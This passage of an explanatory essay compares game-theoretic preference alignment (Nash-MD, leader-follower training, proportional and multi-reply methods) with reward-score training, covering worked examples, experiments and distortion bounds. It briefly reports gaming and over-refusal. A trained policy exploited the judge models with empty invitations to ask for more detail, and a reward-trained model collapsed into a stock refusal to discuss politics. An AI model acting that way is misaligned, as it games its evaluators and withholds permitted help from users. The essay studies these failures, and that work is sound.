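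This kind of jump happens only when a contest is close to a tie. For the sore knee, a reworded short answer would still beat the long one by about 80% to 20%, so the lottery would never pick the long one. A KL penalty also helps, because a small enough change in the win rates changes the penalised equilibrium only slightly.

### A second policy that answers the first

In the game so far, each player chooses a response without seeing the other's. Pásztor and colleagues let one player go first. They named their method after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of sequential competition. A *leader* gives a response, and a *follower* sees it and tries to produce one that raters prefer. The leader trains to give responses that do well with raters against the follower's best answer.

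For the burn replies with no KL penalty, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. Given these answers, the leader always gives A, which loses by the smallest margin, rather than drawing its reply from a lottery. In this example A is also the accurate reply, but C, the follower's improvement on it, recommends butter.

Pásztor and colleagues go round the cycle to offer a user alternative answers. The training data pool many people's preferences, but each user has their own, and a user who dislikes one answer can ask for another. For the burn question, the leader and follower would offer A, then C, then B. The first reply is the favourite of 40% of users, the first two include the favourite of 65%, and all three include everyone's. Three independent draws from the lottery would show about 69% of users their favourite. Offering alternatives in turn helps with matters of taste, where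 users recognise what they want when they see it, but someone with a burnt hand may not know which reply to reject.

In practice, one language model plays both leader and follower. It produces the follower's response when prompted with the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it.

### What the experiments found

Munos and colleagues ran an early test on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Every trained model beat the starting model at least 94% of the time. The best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained on a reward score. It had trained against an opponent that was mostly the current policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy. Against the same reward-trained model, plain self-play won 48.9%, and training against the fixed reference policy won only 14.8%. The choice of opponent therefore mattered more than whether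 training used a game or a reward. Munos and colleagues say they didn't aim to show that one approach was better, since the two relied on different learned models of preference whose quality could differ.

Swamy and colleagues tested their self-play method on simulated control tasks, including some with noisy or circular preferences. In December 2025, Pásztor and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet explored how well the method works at the scale of language models.

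Their own experiment deals with mixed preferences more directly. It uses the HelpSteer2 prompts and the five attribute models described earlier, each with one vote. They trained three models from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. The first maximised the average of the five fitted scores, the second used Nash-MD, and the third used the leader-and-follower method. They trained each for 1,000 updates and chose each method's settings by its win rate over the starting model.

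Nash-MD beat the reward-based model 60.7% of the time. The leader and Nash-MD were almost level, at 50.3% to 49.7%, and the follower beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time. The follower had the advantage of seeing a first attempt before it wrote, but the extra text alone doesn't explain the result. Nash-MD's revisions of its own answers beat the originals only 49.3% of the time, so training a model to revise seems to have helped.

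The follower's lead over Nash-MD disappeared in larger models. It won 51.1% of comparisons when both started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 49.3% at 3 billion parameters. Nash-MD's win rate against the reward-based model rose to 80.3% and 82.7% at those sizes, although the reward-based model trained for fewer steps because it converged sooner.

### Do higher win rates mean better handling of disagreement?

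The five attribute models supplied the payoffs for Nash-MD's training and were also used to evaluate the results. Nash-MD was trained to win a majority of those five votes, while the reward-based model was trained to raise an average of five scores, where a very high score on one attribute can make up for losing on three others. The evaluation counted votes, which favours Nash-MD. Comparing average scores might have produced a different ranking.

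The reward-based model was also a weak opponent. Pásztor and colleagues found that it had collapsed into repeating one stock reply, an apology for being unable to discuss politics. The attribute models' verdicts show why that reply could still win. These are the win rates over the starting model, judged by one attribute at a time:

| Attribute | Reward-based | Nash-MD | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
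| Coherence | 52.1% | 73.1% | 77.8% |
| Correctness | 38.8% | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Helpfulness | 32.2% | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| Simplicity | 89.2% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Brevity | 84.6% | 85.8% | 83.3% |

If each attribute stands for a group of raters, this table is the best evidence in the experiment that the game handles disagreement well. Nash-MD improved on the starting model for all five groups, while the reward-based model did worse for two of them. But the reward-based model used the average of five separately fitted scores, rather than one Bradley-Terry score fitted to the pooled votes. That average depends on the scale of each score, and simplicity and brevity produced the largest values. A score fitted to the pooled votes would have followed the Borda order, where no attribute can count for more than its share of the votes. The experiment didn't include that method, so the table doesn't show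 how it would have done.

Some of the gains may also come from exploiting the judge's mistakes, since the attribute models often disagreed with the human scores. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the leader answered every prompt with a short, empty invitation to ask for more detail. Few people would want such answers, but the five votes favoured them, so the leader won 85% of comparisons with its starting model.

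In a larger test with a separate judge, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one critic model's feedback and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers. With a correction for answer length, the starting model's win rate was 8.8%, the leader's 35.0% and the follower's 44.6%. A DPO version of the same starting model got 33.4%. Without the correction, the DPO version got 40.2% and the follower 34.5%. The DPO version was trained on answers and feedback from frontier models, so the difference could come from the data as easily as from the objective.

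That test makes it less likely that the gains appear only when the training judge does the scoring. It can't show how the gains were distributed, because a single judge can't be split into a majority and a minority. Measuring the distribution would require training a game policy and a Bradley-Terry policy on the same pooled votes, having new people with known differences judge both, and reporting each group's win rate separately. Neither language-model experiment did this.

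## Does the game treat minorities better?

Until someone runs such an experiment, small worked examples are the best guide to how each method treats a minority. With only two responses and no KL penalty, the methods give the same result. If 51% of raters prefer coffee to tea, both suggest coffee every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this makes both methods very sensitive to small changes in preferences. If 2% of raters switched to tea, both would suggest tea every time.

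The two methods can give different results when there is a third response. Suppose someone asks what to cook for a dinner party, and the model can suggest steak, mushroom risotto or lentil soup. Slightly more than half of the raters like steak best, and the rest are vegetarians.

| Reply | 51% of raters | 49% of raters | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | first | last | 0.51 |
| Risotto | second | first | 0.745 |
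| Soup | last | second | 0.245 |

Steak beats each of the other dishes with 51% of the vote. It is the Condorcet winner, so the game always selects it, although 49% of raters rank it last. The fitted Bradley-Terry score puts risotto first, and every rater ranks risotto first or second, so in this case the older method treats the minority much better.

A defender of the game can answer by removing the soup. With only steak and risotto left, 51% of raters prefer steak, and the score now picks steak too, though no rater has changed their mind. Risotto came first only because it was also compared with soup, which every rater likes less than risotto. If raters compare replies drawn from the model's own output, risotto gets the higher score whenever soup makes up more than 2% of that output. So the score favors the vegetarians' choice only if the model also happened to write a worse vegetarian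 option.

The soup comparisons do show, though, that the vegetarians would take even the soup over steak, which hints at how much they dislike steak. The Borda rule uses this information, but the game doesn't. How useful it is probably depends on how the third reply got into the data.

Removing a reply that the game's lottery never picks, like the soup, leaves the lottery unchanged, but adding one that completes a cycle can change it a great deal. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, give an example with three voters. Two of them prefer y₁ to y₂, so the lottery always picks y₁. When y₃ is added, the full rankings are y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃, y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂ and y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁. These form a cycle with equal margins, so the probability of y₂ rises from 0 to 1/3. The voter who likes y₂ best gains this chance because y₃ beats y₁. The earlier jump with the reworded coffee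 reply needed a near-tie, but here every majority is two to one. Ghasemi and colleagues prove that adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one if the method is to pick a voter at random and give that voter's favourite.

### Lottery weights and group shares

The burn replies show that when the game mixes its replies, the probabilities aren't proportional to the groups' shares of the raters. The table gives each group's share and how often the lottery picks that group's favourite reply, first for the original groups and then after part of the brevity group's share has moved to the accuracy group.

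| Group | Original share | Favourite's probability | Later share | Favourite's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 50% | 49.9% | 50% |
| Brevity | 35% | 20% | 25.1% | 0.2% |
| Warmth | 25% | 30% | 25% | 49.8% |

In the original population, the brevity group is larger than the warmth group but sees its favourite response less often than the warmth group sees its own. In the later population, the groups are almost exactly the same size, yet the warmth group's favourite appears about 250 times as often as the brevity group's.

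A reply loses probability in this lottery for every rater who ranks it second. The accuracy raters rank the short reply second, so its probability falls towards zero as their share of the pool approaches half. A minority therefore does badly in this lottery when many other raters find its favourite acceptable and rank it second.

### Diversity from the penalty

Trained policies rarely give the same reply every time, partly because of the KL penalty. In the sore-knee example, the game seemed to treat the minority better than the score did at the same τ. Repeating the calculation for other win rates, again with an even reference policy, shows that the extra variety in the game's replies depends little on what people want.

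| Win rate of the short answer | Score, τ = 1 | Game, τ = 1 | Score, τ = 0.1 | Game, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 57% | over 99% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99% |

Each entry is how often the trained policy gives the short answer. In the bottom row nobody prefers the long answer, yet at τ = 1 the game's policy gives it 38% of the time because the penalty keeps the policy close to the even split it started from.

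The game also stays close to the reference policy when that policy is uneven. Suppose the reference gives the long answer 90% of the time, although only a fifth of raters want it. At τ = 1, the game's policy gives it 87% of the time and the score's policy 69%. The college assistant has the opposite problem, because its reference policy mentions the Pell Grant only 10% of the time and 20% of students want to hear about it. The score reduces the share of answers that mention the grant to 2.7%, and the game reduces it to 7.6%. Lowering the game's τ to about 0.22 makes the two penalties equally strong for this win rate, so the game's share also falls to 2.7%.

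If a game-trained model produces more varied output, experimenters need to check whether the variety reflects disagreement among raters or comes from the reference policy. One way to test this is to include prompts on which nearly all raters agree. A policy that reflects disagreement should vary much less on those prompts.

### Can a different payoff match the population?

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a better payoff could produce the right mixture if the penalty can't. Its target is the preference-matching policy of Xiao and colleagues, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)) when the win rates follow a Bradley-Terry model. For coffee and tea, the target is 51/49.

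They keep the game but replace the win rate P with Ψ(P), where Ψ is any function the designer chooses. They first work out which functions make the game always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. Ψ(P) must be at least Ψ(½) when P is above one half, and strictly less than Ψ(½) when P is below it. This requirement is weak, since Ψ doesn't have to increase steadily with P.

Shi and colleagues count this as a strength, because a learned preference model can get the win rates badly wrong and still lead to the right winner, as long as it gets the direction of every majority right. It is a disadvantage for minorities, because a game that depends only on the direction of each majority treats a 49% minority the same as a 1% minority. Bradley-Terry win rates without ties always have a Condorcet winner, so under every payoff of this kind the game always selects that one response.

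A designer might then give up on Condorcet winners and look for a payoff that hits the target directly. The main theorem rules this out under two conditions:

- the payoff when both players give the same response is a fixed constant;
- the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, and this function is the same however many responses there are.

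For any payoff that meets both conditions, there is at least one target that is not the game's only solution. The ratio matters because pairwise data can reveal it. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a developer can infer from a win rate of 0.51 that the target probabilities are in the ratio 51 to 49, but not what either probability is when there are other responses. The proof uses the fact that a unique mixed solution must do equally well against every response. The next step is to move a little probability from one response to another and find which functions keep those results equal.

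The payoff can avoid the theorem if it is allowed to depend on the number of responses, n. A player that gives y against y' receives minus the target probability of y' divided by that of y, or n − 1 if the two responses are the same. With coffee and tea, the first player wins 1 if both players choose the same drink. It loses 0.96 if it chooses coffee and the opponent chooses tea, and 1.04 if it chooses tea and the opponent chooses coffee. The most it can guarantee is to break even, by choosing coffee exactly 51% of the time.

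This works in theory, but Shi and colleagues consider it impractical because n is enormous and unknown for a language model. It is also an odd training objective because the player gains by copying its opponent, so the payoff no longer measures which response people prefer.

The theorem doesn't cover penalised games, which can reach the target. One such game has the payoff log(P/(1 − P)) and gives each player a bonus equal to its policy's entropy, as Xiao and colleagues did for the reward score. With Bradley-Terry win rates, the payoff is r(y) − r(y'). Each player's best policy then doesn't depend on what the other does, and both end up with probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)). But this is barely a game, since each player is just training on a score.

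As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, it is also an open question what the target should be when the win rates don't fit a Bradley-Terry model. The burn replies and the dinner suggestions both have win rates that don't fit.

### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues start from a target that makes sense without a Bradley-Terry model, the share of raters who rank each response first. They assume that every rater has a complete ranking and sort the raters into groups by their favourite. They then ask for four properties, or axioms:

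- *Monotonicity*: if some raters move a response up their rankings, its probability doesn't fall.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy gives the first at least as often.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each group's favourite gets at least some positive fraction α of the group's share. At α = 1 the probabilities match the shares exactly.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: there is a ceiling on how often a group can get its favourite by misreporting its other preferences, and the ceiling depends on the group's size. Only a group that includes everyone can push it to 100%.

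Without a penalty, the Borda rule satisfies the first two and the lottery satisfies only the second. In their example, a group manipulates the game by misreporting its preferences. Suppose three groups make up 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of the raters, and each is evenly split about the other groups' favourites. The lottery always gives the first group's favourite. If everyone in the third group claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first's, the lottery gives the third group's own favourite 94% of the time.

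Choosing a rater at random and giving that rater's favourite response satisfies all four axioms. But a developer with only pooled comparisons can't do this, because they can't tell from win rates how many raters put a response first. Kim and colleagues look for the next best method in two steps.

1. For each response, find its lowest win rate against any other response. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each alternative, so its group can't be larger than this lowest win rate, which acts as a cap.
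2. Give each response a probability proportional to its cap.

For the burn replies, the lowest win rates are 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. These add up to one, so the policy is 40/35/25. For the dinner suggestions, the lowest win rates are 0.51, 0.49 and 0, so the policy suggests steak 51% of the time, risotto 49% and soup never. Both policies match the true group shares exactly. This must happen whenever the lowest win rates add up to one, because the true shares also add up to one and none can exceed its option's lowest win rate.

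The caps usually add up to more than one, and then each group's favourite still gets at least the group's share divided by the total of the caps. A developer can compute that total from the win rates, and so knows how strong the guarantee is. In the earlier case where one rater ranks three responses E, D, F and the other F, D, E, every cap is ½ and the total is 1.5. The policy gives each response a third of the time, including D, which is nobody's favourite, so E and F each get two thirds of their group's share. No method could guarantee more from this data. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method using only win rates can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all cases, which is two thirds for three responses but 2% for a hundred.

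### What proportionality costs

No rule can guarantee every group a positive fraction of its share and also always choose the Condorcet winner. The coffee and tea example proves this, because a rule that always suggests coffee gives the tea drinkers nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, b, that lets a developer choose a compromise between the two. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(b × the response's cap) before rescaling. At b = 0 the policy is proportional, and at b = 100 it suggests coffee about 88% of the time. As b grows, the policy approaches a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when one exists.

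An experiment tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, with 100,000 pairwise comparisons sampled in each of 50 runs. It measured how often the film each policy chose beat one picked at random. It also divided each film's probability of being chosen by the share of people who ranked it first, and recorded the lowest ratio for each policy.

| Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio to group share |
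|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 77.8% | 0 |
| Preference game | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional, b = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The game and the score are nearly identical on both measures, and both leave at least one group with nothing. The proportional policy gives every film at least about half of its due, but loses most of the advantage over a random choice. The game was harder to manipulate than the score. A group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under the score and 1.2 points under the game. With b = 1, the proportional policy reduced the average gain to less than a tenth of a point.

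The language-model tests are less clear. Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on simulated raters' choices among ten colours. The proportional version beat the original model 62% of the time, and a version trained with DPO beat it 86% of the time. The proportional version's lowest ratio was 0.09, while DPO's was zero to four decimal places. They also built a dataset of ordinary instructions, with 80% of the raters in one group and 20% in another. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote and judged the answers. When the groups preferred different styles, the lowest ratio was 0.50 for the proportional method and 0.38 for DPO. When the groups differed in expertise, the ratios were nearly the same, at 0.14 and 0.13. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise in how GPT-4.1 sorted the answers, and they describe the results as initial evidence. They didn't train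 a language model with the game, so these tests don't show how it would compare.

The method also uses only first choices. In the dinner example it suggests steak and risotto about equally often, even though risotto is everyone's first or second choice. And it counts every mistaken choice as a real preference. In the first sore-knee population, everyone mildly prefers the short answer and picks it 80% of the time, so the proportional policy would give the long answer to a fifth of users even though nobody prefers it.

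### What a random draw gives one user

A user who asks a question once gets one reply, which the model samples without any information about the user's group. A mixed policy therefore gives steak to 51% of the vegetarians and risotto to 49% of the meat eaters.

Suppose users have the same tastes as the raters. If a policy matches the group shares, the proportion of users who get their favourite reply is the sum of the squared shares. For coffee and tea this is 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02%, slightly less than the 51% who get their favourite when the model always says coffee. For the sore knee it is 68%, compared with 80% when the model always gives the majority's favourite. For the burn replies it is 34.5%, compared with 40% when the model always gives A. The lottery's 50/20/30 split also gives 34.5% of users their favourite, and the two policies always tie on this measure for a cycle of three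 groups like this one.

Randomising therefore satisfies fewer people per question than giving the largest group's favourite, but it gives every group a chance. A tea drinker goes from never seeing tea to seeing it about half the time, which someone who asks for a drink suggestion every week will notice. This seems fair for drinks. It is less attractive for dinner suggestions, because a quarter of all users would get the reply they rank last, whereas always suggesting risotto would avoid that for everyone. For the burn question, giving every group a fair chance means telling a quarter of users to put butter on the burn.

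### Offering several replies

A model can avoid choosing between groups by showing more than one reply. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a model that produces k replies and lets the user pick the best. Its win rate against a rival that produces only one reply is how often a random user finds at least one of the k replies as good as the rival's or better. As k grows, a good method should push this win rate towards 100% against every rival.

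They prove that the best win rate a model can guarantee with k replies against one rival reply is k/(k + 1). One reply guarantees 50%, two guarantee 67%, four guarantee 80% and nine guarantee 90%. No higher guarantee is possible because users might like all the replies equally and choose at random, in which case the model's replies would win k times out of k + 1.

The ordinary preference game reaches the 50% win rate with a single reply but can fail to improve with more. Because coffee is the best single reply, the equilibrium is to suggest it every time, so asking for ten suggestions produces coffee ten times. However many copies of the coffee reply the model shows, 49% of users still prefer a rival that suggests tea.

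Cai and Zheng fix this by changing the game to one with k + 1 players. Each player's payoff is the probability that a random user prefers its response to all of the others' responses. In a symmetric equilibrium every player uses the same policy, so the k + 1 responses are equally likely to be the user's favourite, and each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No player can gain by switching policies, so a response from any other policy also beats k draws from this one at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The model still learns to write one reply at a time, and the developer samples it k times.

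In the coffee and tea example with two replies, if identical replies share a win equally, the three-player equilibrium suggests coffee 53% of the time. With two draws from it, about 75% of users see their favourite drink, up from 51% with the ordinary equilibrium. Two draws from the proportional policy would do about as well. Because the draws are independent, both suggestions are the same drink half the time. A model trained to write both suggestions together could offer one of each and satisfy everybody, but this training is much harder because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with k.

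The guarantee covers only groups larger than 1/(k + 1) of users. If such a group shares a favourite, the policy can't leave it out entirely, because a rival policy that always gave it would win too often. With the same treatment of identical replies, the college assistant wouldn't mention the Pell Grant until it offered at least five replies, because only a fifth of students want to hear about it. With five, each reply would mention the grant about 7% of the time, and a student would see it in at least one of them about 32% of the time.

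Showing fewer replies than a policy was trained for also lowers the win rate it guarantees. A policy trained for nine replies guarantees a win rate of only 10% if the user reads just one. Self-play methods provably reach the equilibrium of the ordinary game, but Cai and Zheng note that there is no such general guarantee for games with three or more players. Like the leader-and-follower method described earlier, the approach also relies on users recognising the reply that is best for them.

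### Three kinds of pluralism

These proposals are often all called pluralism, but they have different aims. Kim and colleagues summarise three kinds that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. *Overton pluralism* means presenting the range of reasonable answers, *steerable pluralism* means adapting the answer to a particular user's values or attributes, and *distributional pluralism* means matching how answers are spread across a population.

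The proportional method aims at the third. Offering several replies comes closest to the first, although what users like can differ from what is reasonable, as the butter example shows. The second requires information about who is asking, which the game's pooled payoffs don't contain.

The preference game isn't designed for any of them. Its mixtures don't follow group shares, and it mixes only when no single response beats all the others. It can still choose an answer that covers several views if enough raters prefer that answer. Suppose the model could also reply "coffee, or tea if you prefer", and every rater ranks this second, behind their own favourite drink. Coffee beats the combined reply by 51% to 49%, so the game still selects coffee alone. The fitted score also puts coffee first, with Borda scores of 0.51 for coffee and 0.50 for the combined reply. If 2% of all raters, all of them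 coffee drinkers, switched to preferring the combined reply over coffee alone, it would beat both single suggestions by 51% to 49%, and both methods would select it every time.

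## Which objective serves the average user better?

Neither method reliably protects minorities, but a developer might settle for answers that are good for users on average. Pooled comparisons can't always show which response has the highest average utility, as the college example showed, but they may still rule out a very bad choice. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how bad each method's choice can get, and the game has the better guarantee.

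### Distortion

In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by the logistic rule. The choice sharpness β is the same for everyone. At β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If the utilities differ by only 0.2, that falls to 73%.

A policy's average utility is the mean utility of its responses across all users. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method always delivers the best achievable average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it always delivers at least half of it. Gölz and colleagues let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so distortion measures the effect of what win rates leave out,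 not the effect of a small sample.

Voting theorists introduced distortion in 2006, assuming that voters never make mistakes. Under that assumption, Borda's rule and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. The problem is easier when users are inconsistent, because the win rates then contain some information about how strong their preferences are.

### The best that any method can guarantee

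The trace is faint, though. In the college example, with values on a scale from 0 to 1 and β = 5, the poorer students (19.9% of the total) might value the reply about the Pell Grant at 1 and every other reply at 0. The richer students might value the grant reply at 0 and each of 99 ordinary replies at 0.1. Against any ordinary reply, the grant reply then wins 99.3% of the poorer students' choices and 38% of the richer students' choices, or half of all choices. Any two ordinary replies also split the choices between them evenly, since each student values them equally.

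Every win rate is one half, so nothing in the data distinguishes the grant reply from the rest. But its average utility is 0.199, while each ordinary reply averages 0.080. A method that uses one comparison per student can do no better than choose at random. Random choice gives the grant reply 1% of the time, for an average utility of 0.081. The best policy, always giving the grant reply, is about 2.4 times as good.

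With more replies, and a weaker preference among the richer students, the ratio approaches

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 2.53 at β = 5 and very close to β/2 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method using one comparison per user can guarantee a lower distortion. If each student answered several questions, a method might detect that the same students keep choosing the grant reply. But the bound still applies to any method that gives no more than an even share of probability to a response that loses to every other by majority. Both the fitted score and the game meet this condition.

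### Proving the game's guarantee

The preference game achieves exactly this distortion, and the proof is short.

1. Let t be a user's utility for y minus the same user's utility for y'. The probability of choosing y exceeds one half by σ(βt) − ½. This curve is steepest at t = 0, where its slope is β/4, and it flattens towards both ends. For positive t it lies below the line (β/4)t. For negative t it lies below the line st, which joins the curve's left end to its middle, with s = σ(β) − ½. At β = 5 the two slopes are 1.25 and 0.493.
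2. Utilities are never negative, and s is smaller than β/4. In both cases, therefore, σ(β[u(y) − u(y')]) − ½ ≤ (β/4)u(y) − s·u(y').
3. Average both sides over all users, and over the responses of two policies π and π'. With U for average utility, this gives P(π ≻ π') − ½ ≤ (β/4)U(π) − s·U(π').
4. Let π be the equilibrium policy and π' the policy with the highest average utility. No policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time, so the left-hand side is at least zero, and s·U(π') ≤ (β/4)U(π).

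Dividing gives U(π')/U(π) ≤ (β/4)/s, which is the earlier formula rewritten. At β = 5 the bound is 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, so the game always achieves at least 39% of the best average utility. Gölz and colleagues prefer β ≈ 4.6, at which a user choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34.

The only fact the proof uses about the best policy is that it was among the equilibrium policy's possible opponents. So a developer can restrict both players to policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, and the same factor holds against the best policy within that limit.

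Developers normally use a KL penalty instead of a limit. The penalised equilibrium also solves the game in which the limit equals its own divergence from the reference policy, so it has the same guarantee, but only against policies that stay at least as close to the reference as it does. When the penalty weight τ is very large, this guarantee means very little, because a policy that never moves from its reference is compared only with itself and gets the maximum score of 1.

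### How far the fitted score can fall

For the fitted score without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues' upper bound uses the straight-line argument twice, comparing the Borda winner first with the best response and then with the average response in the comparison data. This squares the factor, so at β = 5 the bound on distortion is 6.42, which means the score achieves at least 16% of the best average utility. They also construct populations in which the score does worse than the game's guarantee at every β, with a distortion that approaches β as β grows. At β = 5 their construction gives 3.48, so the score's worst case lies between 3.48 and 6.42.

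A simple version of their construction has three replies to someone asking how to spend a weekend.

| Reply | 19% of users | 15% of users | 66% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go hiking | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.264 |
| Go climbing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.097 |

At β = 5, hiking beats climbing with 50.2% of the vote and staying at home with 56.3%, so the game's solution is always to suggest hiking, which is also best on average. Staying at home beats climbing with 52.4%. If the model writing the replies suggests climbing 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, most comparisons involve climbing, and staying at home does slightly better against climbing than hiking does. Staying at home then has a Borda score of 0.513, against 0.508 for hiking, so the fitted score puts it first. Staying at home gives 37% of the best average utility, less than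 the game's guaranteed minimum. If raters compared all the pairs equally often, the fitted score would also put hiking first.

A KL limit can make maximizing the score far worse for the average user. Suppose raters mostly judge replies against expert-written answers, which the model being trained would almost never write. The model normally gives either a plain answer or a technical one. Most users (97%) value the expert's answer at 1, the plain answer at 0.2 and the technical answer at 0. The other 3% are specialists who value the technical answer at 1 and the other two at 0.

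The expert's answer nearly always wins, losing to the technical answer 3.6% of the time and to the plain answer 3.2% of the time. If the expert's answer makes up 99% of the responses in the comparisons, the technical answer gets a higher fitted score than the plain one. This matters only if the policy can't learn to write the expert's answer, which scores highest. If a KL limit prevents that, the policy moves to the technical answer, which has an average utility of 0.03, instead of the plain one, which has 0.194. The preference game favors the plain answer because it beats the technical one directly with 71% of the vote.

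In this example, the answer with the highest score is 6.5 times worse than the best answer. At β = 10, specialists can produce the same reversal when they are only about 0.06% of users, provided the expert's answer makes up an even larger share of the comparisons. The ratio is then about 330. Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with β, while the game's factor at β = 10 is 5.

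These examples depend on comparison data that look very different from the model's own output, and the mismatch must increase with β. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly the score can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. This gap matters because InstructGPT's contractors, for example, ranked the model's own outputs. The exponential result is more relevant to a developer who reuses old comparisons or buys a dataset of other models' answers.

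So far the two responses in each comparison have been separate draws from one distribution. If a developer can choose which responses to pair, the score's distortion has no upper bound at any β, even without a KL limit. The proof uses three equal groups of users and a long chain of responses. The first response gives every group a utility of 1/3. Each later response reduces the best-off group's utility to zero and raises each other group's utility by slightly less than half of the amount lost. At β = 5, the second response gives the groups utilities of 0, 0.488 and 0.488. It beats the first with 50.9% of the vote, although its average utility is lower.

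Each response in the chain beats the one before it while the average utility shrinks towards zero. If raters almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise all the way along it, and the last and worst response comes first. McKelvey's chain of majority votes leads to unpopular points in much the same way. The game's guarantee doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, provided raters compare every pair sometimes. (Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.)

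### What a worst-case guarantee leaves out

A better guarantee doesn't mean a better result for every population. Suppose that in the college example at β = 5, poorer students are now 19% of the total and there are only three replies: the full grant reply, one ordinary reply, and a vague mention of financial aid. The poorer students value the vague reply at 0.5 and the richer students at 0.

The ordinary reply beats the grant reply with 50.5% of the vote and the vague reply with 51.9%, so the game always selects the ordinary reply, which has an average utility of 0.081. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted score ranks the grant reply first because it beats the vague reply with 58.1% of the vote. The grant reply has the highest average utility, 0.19. The game's average is 43% of that, just above its guaranteed minimum.

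How often either kind of population occurs has to be measured. In the film experiment by Kim and colleagues, the score and the game won almost equally often against a random choice. The typical difference may therefore be much smaller than the worst case, though a win rate doesn't measure utility.

Some evidence suggests that losses in real populations are smaller than worst-case theorems imply. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) study users who rank responses without mistakes and whose utilities are weighted sums of d features. In theory, the lowest distortion that a randomised rule can guarantee grows like the square root of d. They also used real preference data from users of the MovieLens film site and from 100 people who rated five statements about abortion. For each set of rankings, they calculated the largest loss possible under any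 utilities consistent with those rankings. This loss fell as d rose, the opposite of the theoretical trend. The result doesn't establish whether a developer should use the game or the score.

The game's guarantee also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium exactly. If the trained policy wins only 45% of comparisons against the best policy instead of at least 50%, one side of step 4 of the proof falls by 0.05. At β = 5, this lowers the guaranteed average utility by 0.05/1.25 = 0.04. If the best average utility is 0.2, the guarantee falls from 39% of that value to about 19%. Errors in the learned win rates weaken the guarantee in a similar way. Gölz and colleagues show that these errors shrink as more users answer, but slowly for pairs that raters seldom compare, and raters never see most of the possible pairs of language-model responses.

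Gölz and colleagues also treat each prompt separately and assume that the policy can set every response's probability freely. These assumptions help both methods, so the theorem doesn't show which one loses more performance when a network has to generalise from one prompt to another.

Putting everyone's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1 is a strong assumption, because a user's choices depend only on the product of β and the utility gap. A user who cares twice as much as another but answers less carefully, with half the β, therefore produces the same data. If β varies between users, the win rates give less weight to the careless ones, however much they care.

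Distortion also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to every user, no method could have a distortion above 2, because the highest possible average utility is 1.

Most importantly for a population that disagrees, an average doesn't show who benefits. Suppose 51% of users prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea, and each values their preferred drink at 1 and the other at 0. A policy that always suggests coffee has an average utility of 0.51, the highest possible. Its distortion is therefore 1, the best possible value, even though 49% of users get no utility.

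Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives every user 2 points with one that gives half the users 3 points and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but *Nash welfare*, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Gölz and colleagues accept that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient, and they list a measure of fairness among their open problems.

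### When utility is distance

Another version of distortion places users and responses at points in a space. The farther a response is from a user, the worse it serves them, and users always prefer the nearer of two responses. The aim is now a low average distance, so distortion is the chosen response's average distance from users divided by the smallest average available. The rule must choose a response using only the preferences, without the positions. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, explain that a good guarantee is hard to achieve in this model because it has to hold for every arrangement of points that fits the preferences.

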